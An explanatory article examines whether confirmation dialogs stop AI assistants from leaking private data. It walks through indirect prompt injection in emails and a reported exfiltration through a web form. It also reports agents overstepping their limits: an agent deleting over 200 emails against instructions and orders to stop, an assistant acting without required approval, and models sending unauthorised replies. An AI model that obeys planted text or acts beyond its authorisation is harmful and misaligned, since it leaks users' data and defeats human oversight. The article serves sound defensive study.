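# Do confirmation dialogs stop AI assistants from sending private data?

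## How can an AI assistant leak data by email, and where does the user's approval come in?

AI assistants are language-model systems that read a person's mail, files and calendar and act for that person through tools such as email and chat. Because the same system can both read private data and send it, it can leak that data while doing an ordinary task. One safeguard is a confirmation dialog, a screen that shows what the assistant proposes to send and waits for the user to approve, edit or refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of approval as the most common and simplest safeguard for such systems.

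In a hypothetical case, a purchasing manager at a furniture company asks her AI assistant to reply to a timber supplier's email asking for next quarter's delivery dates. The email also contains an instruction for AI software to include the terms the company has agreed with its other suppliers. The assistant's draft gives the delivery dates, followed by the price and expiry date in the company's confidential contract with a rival sawmill.

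### From a request to a tool call

A language model produces text and cannot open a mailbox or send a message by itself. Developers make these actions possible by describing tools to the model, each with a name, a purpose and a list of arguments. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names one tool and supplies its arguments. The application runs the matching code, sends the result back to the model, and receives either a final answer or another tool call. The guide's sample code includes a function named send_email, which takes two arguments, "to" and "body".

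Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own." When a model calls a tool to send an email, it only outputs a request to send it.

The loop runs several times for the purchasing manager. The model calls a mail-search tool, and the application returns the supplier's message, including the planted paragraph. The model then calls a file tool, and the application returns the sawmill contract. Finally, the model calls send_email, with the supplier's address in one argument and the whole reply, including the contract terms, in the other. At this point the application has the complete message, but nothing has left the company.

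A confirmation dialog belongs in that gap. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this runtime approval and identifies it as the only category of safeguard that pauses the agent to ask a human for a decision. In most of the 15 systems the paper examines, the user approves one command or call at a time. The manager would therefore see the final send_email call, and perhaps the earlier calls as separate requests, without being shown how they are connected.

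### How planted text changes the draft

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. An assistant that does this is a hijacked assistant. A leaking draft is an email proposed by a hijacked assistant that would give private data to someone who should not have it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A database can keep commands separate from stored data, so that it never runs a customer's name as an instruction, but a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the manager's request and the supplier's paragraph. Training can teach a model to give the user's words priority,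 and developers can mark outside content as data, but neither measure creates a true separation inside the model. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone can persuade to use privileges they lack on their behalf. The supplier, for example, has no access to the company's contract folder but could exploit the assistant's.

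The planted text also doesn't have to look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. It read like a colleague's follow-up on restructuring papers and included an assurance that the assistant had full authority to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In testing, it worked half the time. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore also guards the actions an attack would exploit. An attack needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In the supplier case, the source is the incoming message and the sink is send_email.

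Models differ in how often these attacks succeed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked across several models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

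Fixed collections of attacks make a model look more secure than it is, though, according to the system card. Gray Swan ran an attacking program trained on the same coding scenarios used in the test. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, the program succeeded at least once in 31 of 40. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, it succeeded in 18. Real attackers seldom get such favourable conditions, but they can send one email to a thousand inboxes.

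Attackers have also started trying this. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) said the company had not yet seen attackers use the technique in significant numbers. By October 2026, the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

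### The same leak without an attacker

The same leak can happen without a planted paragraph. If the supplier asks in good faith whether its prices are competitive, the assistant may look up the sawmill contract and quote it because the figures answer the question. The manager again faces a draft that would leak the contract figures, this time because the assistant misjudged what the company may share with whom, not because someone tricked it.

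In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between "attribution confusion" and data-flow violations. Attribution confusion occurs when an agent mistakes an instruction in outside content for the user's own. In a data-flow violation, sensitive material ends up somewhere it should not be, even though every tool call fits what the user wanted. In one of their examples, an assistant reads passwords while fixing a program and later includes them in an outgoing email.

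Qu and colleagues sort failures by the rule the agent broke, not by who caused the breach, so their categories do not map neatly onto hijacking and misjudgement. In another of their data-flow examples, planted text in a log file causes the agent to put the secrets into a report for a teammate. They also describe a case between hijacking and misjudgement, in which hostile content skews the agent's reasoning without giving it any instruction. A supplier could do this by falsely saying that the two firms had agreed to be open about prices.

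Making an assistant better at resisting planted instructions does not stop it from oversharing unprompted. An attacker can study the confirmation dialog and get past it by choosing wording that makes the disclosure look routine or a channel that triggers no dialog. An assistant's own mistakes occur wherever it is bad at judging what is private, and they are not designed to get past the dialog. A finding about how well people catch one kind of leak therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

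### What must hold for approval to stop the leak

OpenAI advises users to check, whenever an agent asks for confirmation, that the action looks right and that the information is appropriate to share. The manager can follow that advice only if several things have already gone right. Once the assistant has written a draft containing the private data, approval stops the leak only if three conditions hold.

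- **The dialog appears**, with probability *a*. Some applications send certain messages without asking, and users can often turn the question off. An unattended agent, which an incoming message or a schedule starts with no user watching, has nobody to ask.
- **The dialog shows the leaking part and binds to it**, with probability *d*, given that it appears. Binding is the guarantee that the action carried out is exactly the one the user saw and approved. The condition fails if the sawmill's prices sit in an attachment that the dialog lists only by file name, or if the message changes after the click.
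- **The user refuses**, with probability *r*, given both of the above. Deleting the contract terms before sending counts as refusing.

Hossain and colleagues give an example in which the middle condition fails. A user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report file. The approval request then shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name, so a careful reader would find nothing to object to.

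The chance that approval stops the leak is the product of the three:

P(leak stopped) = *a* × *d* × *r*

With the invented values *a* = 0.9, *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.36. Out of 100 leaking drafts, 10 go out without any dialog, 18 go out after a dialog that hid the leak, and 36 go out even though the dialog showed the manager the contract terms. The approval step stops the remaining 36. If the manager caught every leak she could see, the result would rise to 0.72. The other 28 drafts would still go out, because she saw either no dialog or one that hid the leak.

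The three values can be multiplied even if they are not independent, because *d* and *r* are conditional on what comes before them. But all three must describe the same kind of leak. A value of *r* from an experiment with obvious disclosures is weak evidence about a disclosure that an attacker has disguised as routine business.

The formula also leaves out refusals by users who are not shown the leak. These users sometimes refuse on a hunch or because they have changed their minds. If *s* is the chance of such a refusal, the full expression is *a* × (*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *s*). An invented *s* of 0.1 raises the result only from 0.36 to about 0.38.

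*s* can be much larger than that in an experiment. Hossain and colleagues gave 20 volunteers a conventional prompt that briefly described each action but left out its exact arguments, and the volunteers still refused 54 of 120 proposals that broke the user's rules. Some of the descriptions may have revealed the problem. The volunteers also had nothing to do except review, and half of what they reviewed was malicious. Neither is typical of a manager clearing her inbox, so the simplification is probably closer to the truth for everyday use than the experiment suggests.

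### Why one approval rate is not enough

Studies of approval mostly count users' decisions. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful proposals that users approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless proposals they approve. With the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues found an unsafe approval rate of 55.0% and a legitimate approval rate of 91.7%.

In an experiment where every proposal comes with a dialog, *a* is 1, and under the simplification above the unsafe approval rate equals 1 − *d* × *r*. It equals 1 − *r* only where the leak is in plain view and the approval binds. A high unsafe approval rate can therefore result from inattentive people or an uninformative screen, depending on what the participants could see.

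The legitimate approval rate matters because users can lower the unsafe approval rate just by refusing more emails. A manager who refuses every email has an unsafe approval rate of zero, but the assistant can't send any email for them. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose a new warning cuts unsafe approvals from 50% to 25% (the figures are again invented). If legitimate approvals fall from 90% to 45% over the same period, the warning has halved approvals of both kinds, and users are no better at telling a leak from a normal reply. If legitimate approvals stayed near 90%, the same drop in unsafe approvals would mean that users had learned to tell the difference.

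A small drop in approvals of legitimate emails also matters more in an office than in that study, where each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless proposals. Almost everything a real assistant drafts is harmless. Suppose one draft in 1,000 leaks, and a stricter dialog lowers the unsafe approval rate by 30 percentage points and the legitimate rate by 6. Over 1,000 drafts, it stops 0.3 additional leaks and holds up about 60 additional harmless emails, or roughly 200 for every leak stopped. That may be acceptable to protect the sawmill's prices, but a manager who has to deal with that many held-up replies may well turn the dialog off, which would make *a* zero.

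## When do assistants ask before sending, and who decides that they ask?

The product, its settings and sometimes the model itself determine whether the purchasing manager would have seen a confirmation dialog and whether she can turn it off.

### Defaults in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four permission levels for the apps a user connects to ChatGPT, such as Gmail and Outlook. With "Always ask", ChatGPT shows a dialog before it reads or changes anything. With "Allow read actions", it shows the dialog only before changes. "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT approve low-risk actions automatically, and "Allow all actions" removes the dialog for every supported action. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, "Allow low-risk actions" is the default, which an account, workspace, app or connection setting can override.

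An email probably doesn't count as low-risk, because OpenAI lists sending an email, message, comment or invitation among the actions that may need additional review. That review can end in a refusal instead of a dialog. OpenAI gives examples of risky actions but no rule for identifying them, so the manager can't work out beforehand which of her messages the assistant will ask about.

In Gmail, Docs, Chat and Google's other office apps, the user can review, edit and confirm a preview card before Gemini sends an email or schedules a meeting, according to Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026).

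According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, except in Auto mode. In Auto mode, a program checks the action in the user's place, and the email goes out without a dialog unless the program flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions.

| Assistant | Before an email goes out, by default | What the user sees | Can the user choose "always allow"? | Described by |
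|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with connected apps | A dialog or a refusal if the send counts as higher-risk | A card naming the app and the proposed action | On some personal accounts, but not for actions that need extra safety review | OpenAI |
| Gemini in Workspace | A dialog | An editable preview of the email or meeting | Google's announcement mentions no such option | Google |
| Claude, outside Auto mode | A dialog | A request to approve the action | Yes, unless the organisation forbids it | Anthropic |
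| Claude, in Auto mode | An automated check, with no dialog unless the check or the organisation calls for one | Usually nothing | Not needed; "Always ask" restores the dialog where available | Anthropic |

Of Claude's two rows, the one for Auto mode has recently become the more important. On October 22, 2026, in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A manager on a Team plan who keeps the default in a new session may therefore never see the reply to her supplier before Claude sends it.

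Even when a dialog appears, the user may have to click again to see the full email. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer clicked "Details" to read the exact message before clicking "Allow", but someone in a hurry could skip the first click.

### Who can change the setting

Users can loosen most of these settings with a standing rule, a decision made in advance that covers a whole class of actions. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, written when Claude still asked by default, suggests requiring approval at first and relaxing that requirement once the user is comfortable with the quality and tone of the replies. This is sensible advice about tone, but a month of well-written replies to ordinary emails is little evidence of what the assistant would do with an instruction planted in an email, since the user may not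 have received such an email.

Many people turn off the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, start in a mode that skips them all. Coding agents ask far more often than an email assistant would, so the share for email may be lower. Claude's browser extension has a similar mode, called "Skip all approvals". Anthropic says that in this mode Claude doesn't pause to ask, and no automatic check replaces the user's approval.

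The manager's employer may have already decided whether the assistant asks before sending. On Claude's business plans, Anthropic lets an organisation's owners set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and employees cannot override the choice. Anthropic suggests, for example, letting Claude search and summarise email but not send it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT administrators choose which Outlook actions to enable, and that members of a managed workspace don't get the "Always allow" button. An employer can also let everyone's assistant send without asking.

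OpenAI has stricter rules for financial transactions than for email. According to OpenAI, when a ChatGPT plugin proposes a trade, the user must confirm each transaction in a flow that the financial provider controls, and a saved permission doesn't count as permission to trade. The manager's email has no such second check. She grants permission to send when she connects Gmail to Claude, and any later request for confirmation comes from Claude's application.

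### A dialog in the code or a request in words

An assistant may ask before sending because the application requires it or because the model chooses to, and the two designs differ in what happens when the model goes wrong. In the first, the application holds every send_email call until the user approves it. The code checks the tool's name and the saved permissions, and nothing the model writes can skip that step. In the second, the application runs every call it receives, and the user sees a question only if the model writes one instead of making the call. The model might do so because it judges the action risky or because someone told it to confirm first.

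The distinction matters most under attack. Approval is meant to catch cases where the model has mistaken what its user wants, but if the same model decides whether to ask, it can fail to ask in those cases. Text that gets the assistant to quote the sawmill's prices might also lead it to conclude that the manager has already agreed to the reply. So *a*, the probability that a dialog appears, could be 0.95 for ordinary replies (an invented figure) and far lower for drafts that leak private data.

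Claude's Auto mode combines the two designs. The application sends every tool call to a separate classifier, so the model that wrote the email cannot skip the check. The classifier is also a model, and whether the manager sees a dialog depends on its judgement.

Vendors' wording doesn't always make clear which design they use. Google says that Gemini in Workspace "presents" its preview card before a send. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says only that Spark, a more autonomous agent that can also run on a schedule, is "designed to ask" before sending communications, and adds that its safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks. Gemini Agent places the approval earlier. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes the user going through a plan and tapping "Confirm" for each task, or "Confirm all". Approving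 the task of answering a supplier is a much weaker check than reading the answer before it is sent.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from the outside between late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's Codex. They set permissions and then watched whether the agents followed them. Claude once created a draft without asking, even though its email tool was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the application had marked the call as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

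A draft is not sent to anyone, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The log entry is better evidence, and it shows that "Needs approval" did not make every change wait for a click. Michael and Roesner concluded that a model was sometimes reviewing the calls without notice, and the only way they found to switch this off was to withdraw the tool. Anthropic currently advises people who want to approve actions themselves to use Manual mode or, where a tool offers it, "Always ask".

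In chat mode, ChatGPT required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers could not grant approval in advance. OpenAI's current settings are looser. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote browser, the researchers could not set permissions at all, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking, though it needed permission to do so in chat mode.

### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

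OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through a messaging app. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used it to sort her email. She wrote on X that she had told it to confirm before acting, and then watched it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

TechBriefly (2026) quotes her request that OpenClaw look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her real one it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots from her thread that show her ordering the agent to stop while it kept running commands. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer.

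According to VelvetShark's guide to OpenClaw's memory, this happened because the instruction existed only in the conversation. When a conversation grows longer than the model can take in at once, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, and anything not saved to a file can be lost. That would also explain why the trial went well, since a small inbox is less likely to exceed the limit.

Nobody attacked Yue's agent, and no data leaked. Her safeguard was an instruction that had to stay in the model's context, and it was lost without any sign to her. If the software had required her to click to approve each deletion, losing the instruction would not have mattered. A purchasing manager who types "always check with me before you email a supplier" into a chat has the same protection Yue had, unless the application also enforces the rule.

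### When the model judges what the user authorised

A model can also retain its instructions but misjudge what they permit. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, measured how often email assistants send replies that the user has not authorised. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which claimed some authority for an automatic reply in one version and made a neutral request in the other. The assistant could send email, and its general instructions allowed it to do so when appropriate. In the relevant condition, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any replies.

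| Model | Unauthorised replies, neutral email | Unauthorised replies, email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign-70B, the same model with training against prompt injection | 85.1% | 88.2% |

The false claim of authority increased overstepping by only three or four percentage points. Most of the overstepping happened without it, though some of the neutral emails said that an automated reply would be fine. Training against prompt injection increased the overstepping in this test. Yet neither model sent any replies when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave them 4,300 injections from an earlier public contest, so a perfect score on familiar attacks did not show how well the models stayed within the limits of their task.

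Both models are much weaker than the assistants in the first table, so we can't assume the percentages apply to those assistants. In up to 65% of cases in another of the paper's experiments, agents treated authorisation for one request as covering a different request in the same message. The supplier's email mixes two requests in the same way.

These test assistants had no confirmation dialog. Only the model's judgement of what the user had authorised could stop an incoming email from triggering an outgoing one. An assistant that decides for itself when to ask relies on the same judgement, so it has no reason to ask if it judges that it already has permission.

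### How common is approval across products?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers 21 production systems as of April 2026. Of these, 15 offer runtime approval, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write policies. The policies are often written in ordinary language in a file the model reads. The paper harshly criticizes this kind of policy because enforcement depends on the model's own compliance, which is no better than having the agent promise to behave. Yue's instruction was a policy of this kind, but less durable because it wasn't in a file.

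The figure of 15 out of 21 counts products that have an approval feature, whether or not it is on by default. Many of the products are also coding tools that rarely send email, so the figure is not an estimate of *a*. The survey is also dated. In April it found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, but Anthropic describes Auto mode as doing that and has since made it the default.

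Of the 21 research proposals for user-controlled permissions that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only three ask the user to decide at the moment of action. Twelve try to spare users the work of specifying permissions, for instance by predicting what they would allow. Twelve enforce their rules deterministically, so the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer, and eleven state the rules in a formal language. No proposal fully achieves all of this. By contrast, four of the five commercial agents relied on asking the user at least some of the time, and the usual alternative was a model's review that users could barely see or control.

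Only six of the proposals clearly let people change their minds later. Commercial agents did better, but Michael and Roesner found a problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. A new session starts without the folder permissions of earlier ones, while an old session keeps them, so a user who reopens it months later gives the agent access to those folders again.

### Skills that tell agents not to ask

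People increasingly give agents skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular kind of task. An agent loads a skill when it's relevant to the task, which adds the skill's text to the agent's instructions. Users copy skills from one another, so the manager's assistant can end up with a stranger's instruction about when to ask, even if she has never read it.

Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for lines that loosen or tighten human oversight. They used 36 search patterns to find possibly relevant passages, labelled 2,097 of them by hand with a language model as second coder, and trained a classifier to label the rest. About 88,000 skills (5.8%) contained at least one line that loosens oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking the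 user. Lines that tighten it, such as an instruction to wait for explicit approval, appeared in 16.9% of skills.

In a hand-labelled test, the classifier found only 61% of the loosening lines, and 70% of the lines it flagged were correctly identified, so 5.8% is more likely too low than too high. About 70% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally. Most were probably there for convenience. For example, a skill for publishing software is tiresome to use if it stops at every step. Under a small group of these lines, starting the skill counts as the user's approval of everything it then does.

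Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with loosening lines accounted for half of all the copies that contained one. People who adapted a skill seldom changed its oversight instructions. Security scanners were of limited help because they are designed to detect malicious content, and a line like "don't ask for confirmation" isn't malicious. The better of the two scanners that the researchers tried caught 46% of loosening lines, and most of what it flagged was something else.

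The study counts written instructions and doesn't measure whether agents obey them. Much of the collection concerns programming, where a common loosening line adds an option that suppresses a command's own prompts. Skills that mention passwords or other credentials had lower odds of containing a loosening line than comparable skills. An office assistant's skills may follow a different pattern.

Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the agent's software enforces from those that exist only because of an instruction. A line in a skill that loosens confirmation rules can cancel such an instruction. It cannot remove a dialog that the software enforces, but it can steer the agent towards an action that the software allows without one.

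### Routes that a send dialog does not cover

A confirmation dialog on send_email covers only that tool, and data can leave through others. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published by the security company PromptArmor in January 2026, describes such a case in the email product Superhuman. In the demonstration, the user asked only for a summary of recent mail. One unopened message contained planted instructions, and the assistant's answer submitted the contents of other emails to a web form that the testers controlled. The testers obtained the full text of several sensitive emails, and parts of more than 40 in a single response. Superhuman's makers fixed the problem before PromptArmor published its account.

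PromptArmor found that data could also leave through the assistant's ability to fetch web pages. No email was sent, so a confirmation before sending one would not have stopped the leak. The user approved nothing and had no reason to think that a summary could send data anywhere. This is a problem for permission levels that separate reading from changing things, because a request for a web page also carries information to whoever runs the site. A setting that lets an assistant read without asking protects data only if the application controls where the assistant reads.

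Vendors also have their assistants ask before some other actions that can disclose private data. OpenAI asks ChatGPT users to approve certain links before the assistant visits them. Google says Spark is designed to seek confirmation before submitting web forms or sending communications, and Google requires users to review Spark's planned edits to shared documents. Claude asks before sharing a Drive file under the same conditions in which it asks before sending an email.

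Each addition covers one more route, but an attacker needs only one open route. Suppose the manager's assistant always shows a dialog before sending an email but can load any web address without one. Then *a* is 1 if the contract terms leak by email and 0 if they leak through a web request. Averaging the two would make her look half protected, but if the supplier's planted paragraph gets the assistant to use a web request, she has no protection, however carefully she reads her email drafts.

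## Do people notice private information in a draft they did not write?

Even if a dialog shows the purchasing manager her whole reply, she has to notice the sawmill's prices in it and object to sending them. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested how well 300 adults in the United States do this.

### Choosing between two replies

Each participant imagined being in one of six situations, and each situation had 50 participants. They looked through invented notes, calendar entries or messages and wrote what they would normally send. The researchers then introduced an AI agent, showed participants its draft next to their own and, without having mentioned privacy, asked which they would rather use. Participants could also answer that both looked good.

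The researchers took the situations from PrivacyLens, a collection of test cases in which sharing certain items would breach ordinary expectations of privacy. They picked only cases where the agent's draft included all of those items. After choosing, participants rated how harmful disclosing each item would be, this time with a reminder of whose information it was and who would receive it.

| Message | What the agent's draft disclosed | Participants who rated each item harmful | Average share of harmful items in participants' own drafts |
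|---|---|---|---|
| Personal news for colleagues on Slack | The user's money troubles | 50–66% | 42% |
| Facebook post about a trip | Flight and hotel details | 74–88% | 23.3% |
| Reply to a friend who is seeking a job | Another candidate's family crisis | 66–80% | 3% |
| A therapist's Facebook post | A patient's recovery from substance use | 32–50% | 21% |
| Reply to the user's mother about work | Confidential company strategy | 54–64% | 3% |
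| A book editor's Facebook post | Inside information about a coming book | 20–54% | 2% |

Of the 300 participants, 48.0% preferred the agent's draft or judged both good. Only 28.3% chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. The remaining 24% also chose their own, mostly for other reasons, such as wanting a message that sounded like them.

Many of the people who favoured the agent's draft could recognise the problem once someone pointed it out. Sixty-four people favoured that draft and then rated something in it as harmful to disclose. Of these, 56% had explained their choice by saying that the agent's draft contained more detail, which made it seem useful and accurate. Much of the extra detail was private information that the draft leaked. The sawmill's price could likewise make the manager's reply look more thorough.

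### How the researchers calculated the rise in harmful disclosure

Zhang and colleagues counted a disclosure as harmful only if the participant had rated it so. For each person, they divided the number of harmful items in a message by the number of items that person had rated harmful. Anyone who rated nothing harmful was given a score of zero. The average score for participants' own messages was 15.7%.

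The researchers then repeated the calculation with the message each person preferred. It's unclear how to treat people who said both drafts looked good, so they reported a range. The result is 38.4% if they count the agent's draft only for people who strictly preferred it, and 55.0% if they also count it for people who liked both. Zhang and colleagues argue for including people who liked both because an agent's draft goes out by default when the user has no objection.

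Both figures appear too high under the paper's own rule. In one group of 58 people, everyone favoured the agent's draft and nobody rated anything in it harmful, so they should all count as zero. Among the other participants, 64 leaked everything they considered harmful by favouring the agent's draft, and another 29 had already done so in their own drafts. The rest add the equivalent of about 12 more people. The total is about 105 out of 300, or 35%, and the stricter count comes to about 29%. Counting everyone who favoured the agent's draft as leaking everything, including people who saw no harm in it, gives roughly the published 55.0%.

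Harmful disclosure still about doubles on the recalculated figures. The right figure also depends on whose opinion of harm counts. Nothing has gone wrong if a user is happy to tell colleagues about her own debts, but a therapist who posts a patient's progress has exposed the patient even if the therapist sees no harm in it. By the PrivacyLens labels, rather than participants' ratings, all of the 48.0% who favoured the agent's draft were content with a message that leaked everything.

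### From a preference to a refusal

The experiment gives two rough estimates of *r*, the chance that a user refuses a leak the dialog shows. It is 0.52 if every preference for one's own draft counts as a refusal, and 0.28 if only preferences based on privacy count. The lower estimate is probably closer to the manager's case, because she has no draft of her own to fall back on, and if she dislikes the assistant's tone, she may fix the tone and leave the prices in. That estimate is somewhat low, though, since it includes people who never considered the information harmful. Among the 216 people in the groups that saw harm once the researchers asked, 85 (39%) had rejected the agent's draft on privacy grounds.

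Both estimates come from participants comparing two drafts rather than approving a real email, so nobody could refuse to send one or delete a sentence. Writing a reply first may also have made them think harder about what belonged in it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that people would do worse in everyday use. On the other hand, the debts and patients were invented, and a manager who negotiated the sawmill contract herself has more reason to guard it.

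The experiment had no attacker, so the results don't show how people would respond to a hijacked assistant. It also had no harmless drafts from the agent, so it didn't measure how often people would approve a legitimate one. Some participants preferred human writing and would have rejected a clean draft too. The drafts came from 2023 and 2024 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of Claude Sonnet. If newer assistants write better, fewer people might reject their drafts for tone, and those rejections also happen to keep private information from being sent.

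Better writing still matters because many newer models overshared. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 office and household tasks with no attacker involved. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Goel and Gurevych chose scenarios that tended to provoke oversharing, so the percentages help compare agents but don't show how often a typical draft leaks private information.

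### Other evidence on how people review AI drafts

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer drafts and a working send button. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) uses similar materials. Its 450 participants first listed information they considered sensitive, and everyone in one condition then saw an agent disclose at least one of those items. The study measures how this affected people's concern and trust, but not whether they would have caught the disclosure before it was sent.

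Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians then check the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. This evidence concerns medical errors, not privacy.

Clinicians also seem to pick the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. A few types of error were slightly more common in the used drafts, and several of these were omissions, such as not saying when a patient should seek further care.

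Leaked information is an addition to a message, and people may notice additions more easily than omissions. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers checked 50 AI-drafted notes and found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the passage, and the least experienced of the six kept it.

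That is a much better result than the 28.3% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but it comes from a single passage and an easier test. A physician who knows that the patient never had a splint can see that the sentence is false. The manager has to recognise that the sawmill's price, which is correct and relevant to the supplier's business, is going to the wrong person.

Fluent writing may also discourage changes. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants revising scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written ones than in human-written ones. They also rated the AI-written abstracts slightly more readable, at an average of 73.0 against 67.9. The AI-written abstracts may have needed fewer edits, so this doesn't show that participants were careless. But it suggests that a manager will have less reason to stop and reread a polished draft.

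### People disagree about what counts as a leak

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed about what was harmful even after careful prompting. Those in the therapist scenario split evenly on whether it was harmful to reveal that the patient had been sober for 180 days. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a disclosure becomes unacceptable to a particular person.

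Each of 169 participants saw ten scenarios from a pool of 60. For every scenario, they judged nine versions of the same message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one scenario, the least revealing version mentioned that an unnamed friend was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version named Emily and described where she jogged, which support meeting she had attended and her first therapy session. Some participants judged the messages as if the sender had written them, and others as if the sender's AI assistant had sent them automatically.

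In 72% of the 1,650 sets of judgements, participants accepted some versions and rejected others, but they often disagreed about which to accept. Two people who judged the same scenario under the same conditions agreed, on average, on 59% of the versions, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The same person's judgements matched across different scenarios only 64% of the time.

Handing the message to an AI assistant made people less tolerant of names and other identifying details, though not less accepting overall. Recipients' acceptance of messages in which senders fully identified themselves fell by 28 to 30 percentage points. When the message was about someone else, recipients also became more willing to accept detail, as long as nothing identified that person.

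Guo and colleagues highlighted the details and identifiers in each message and asked people directly whether they were comfortable with them, so their results describe what people want when they are paying attention to privacy. Zhang and colleagues measured what people choose when nobody has raised the subject, as is usually the case when the manager is answering a supplier. Her assistant can't correct for this difference by learning one general rule about what is private, because her colleague may consider different things private. For the sawmill contract, though, the company's confidentiality rules matter more than either person's preferences.

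### How much of a long draft can someone read?

The agent's drafts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were only about 50 to 80 words long, so participants could easily have read every word. An assistant's reply to a supplier might be several times longer. In the patient-message studies, the AI drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research in which the drafts contained unnecessary details that physicians then had to edit.

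No published study appears to have varied the length of a draft containing private information and measured how many people noticed it. The nearest evidence comes from *Send to which account?* (2025), which evaluated an AI system that replies to scammers to waste their time. Human reviewers saw 2,760 proposed replies and accepted 72.8% of those between 51 and 200 characters, the highest rate for any length. But 200 characters is about 35 words, and the reviewers were judging whether the replies were good, not whether they contained private information.

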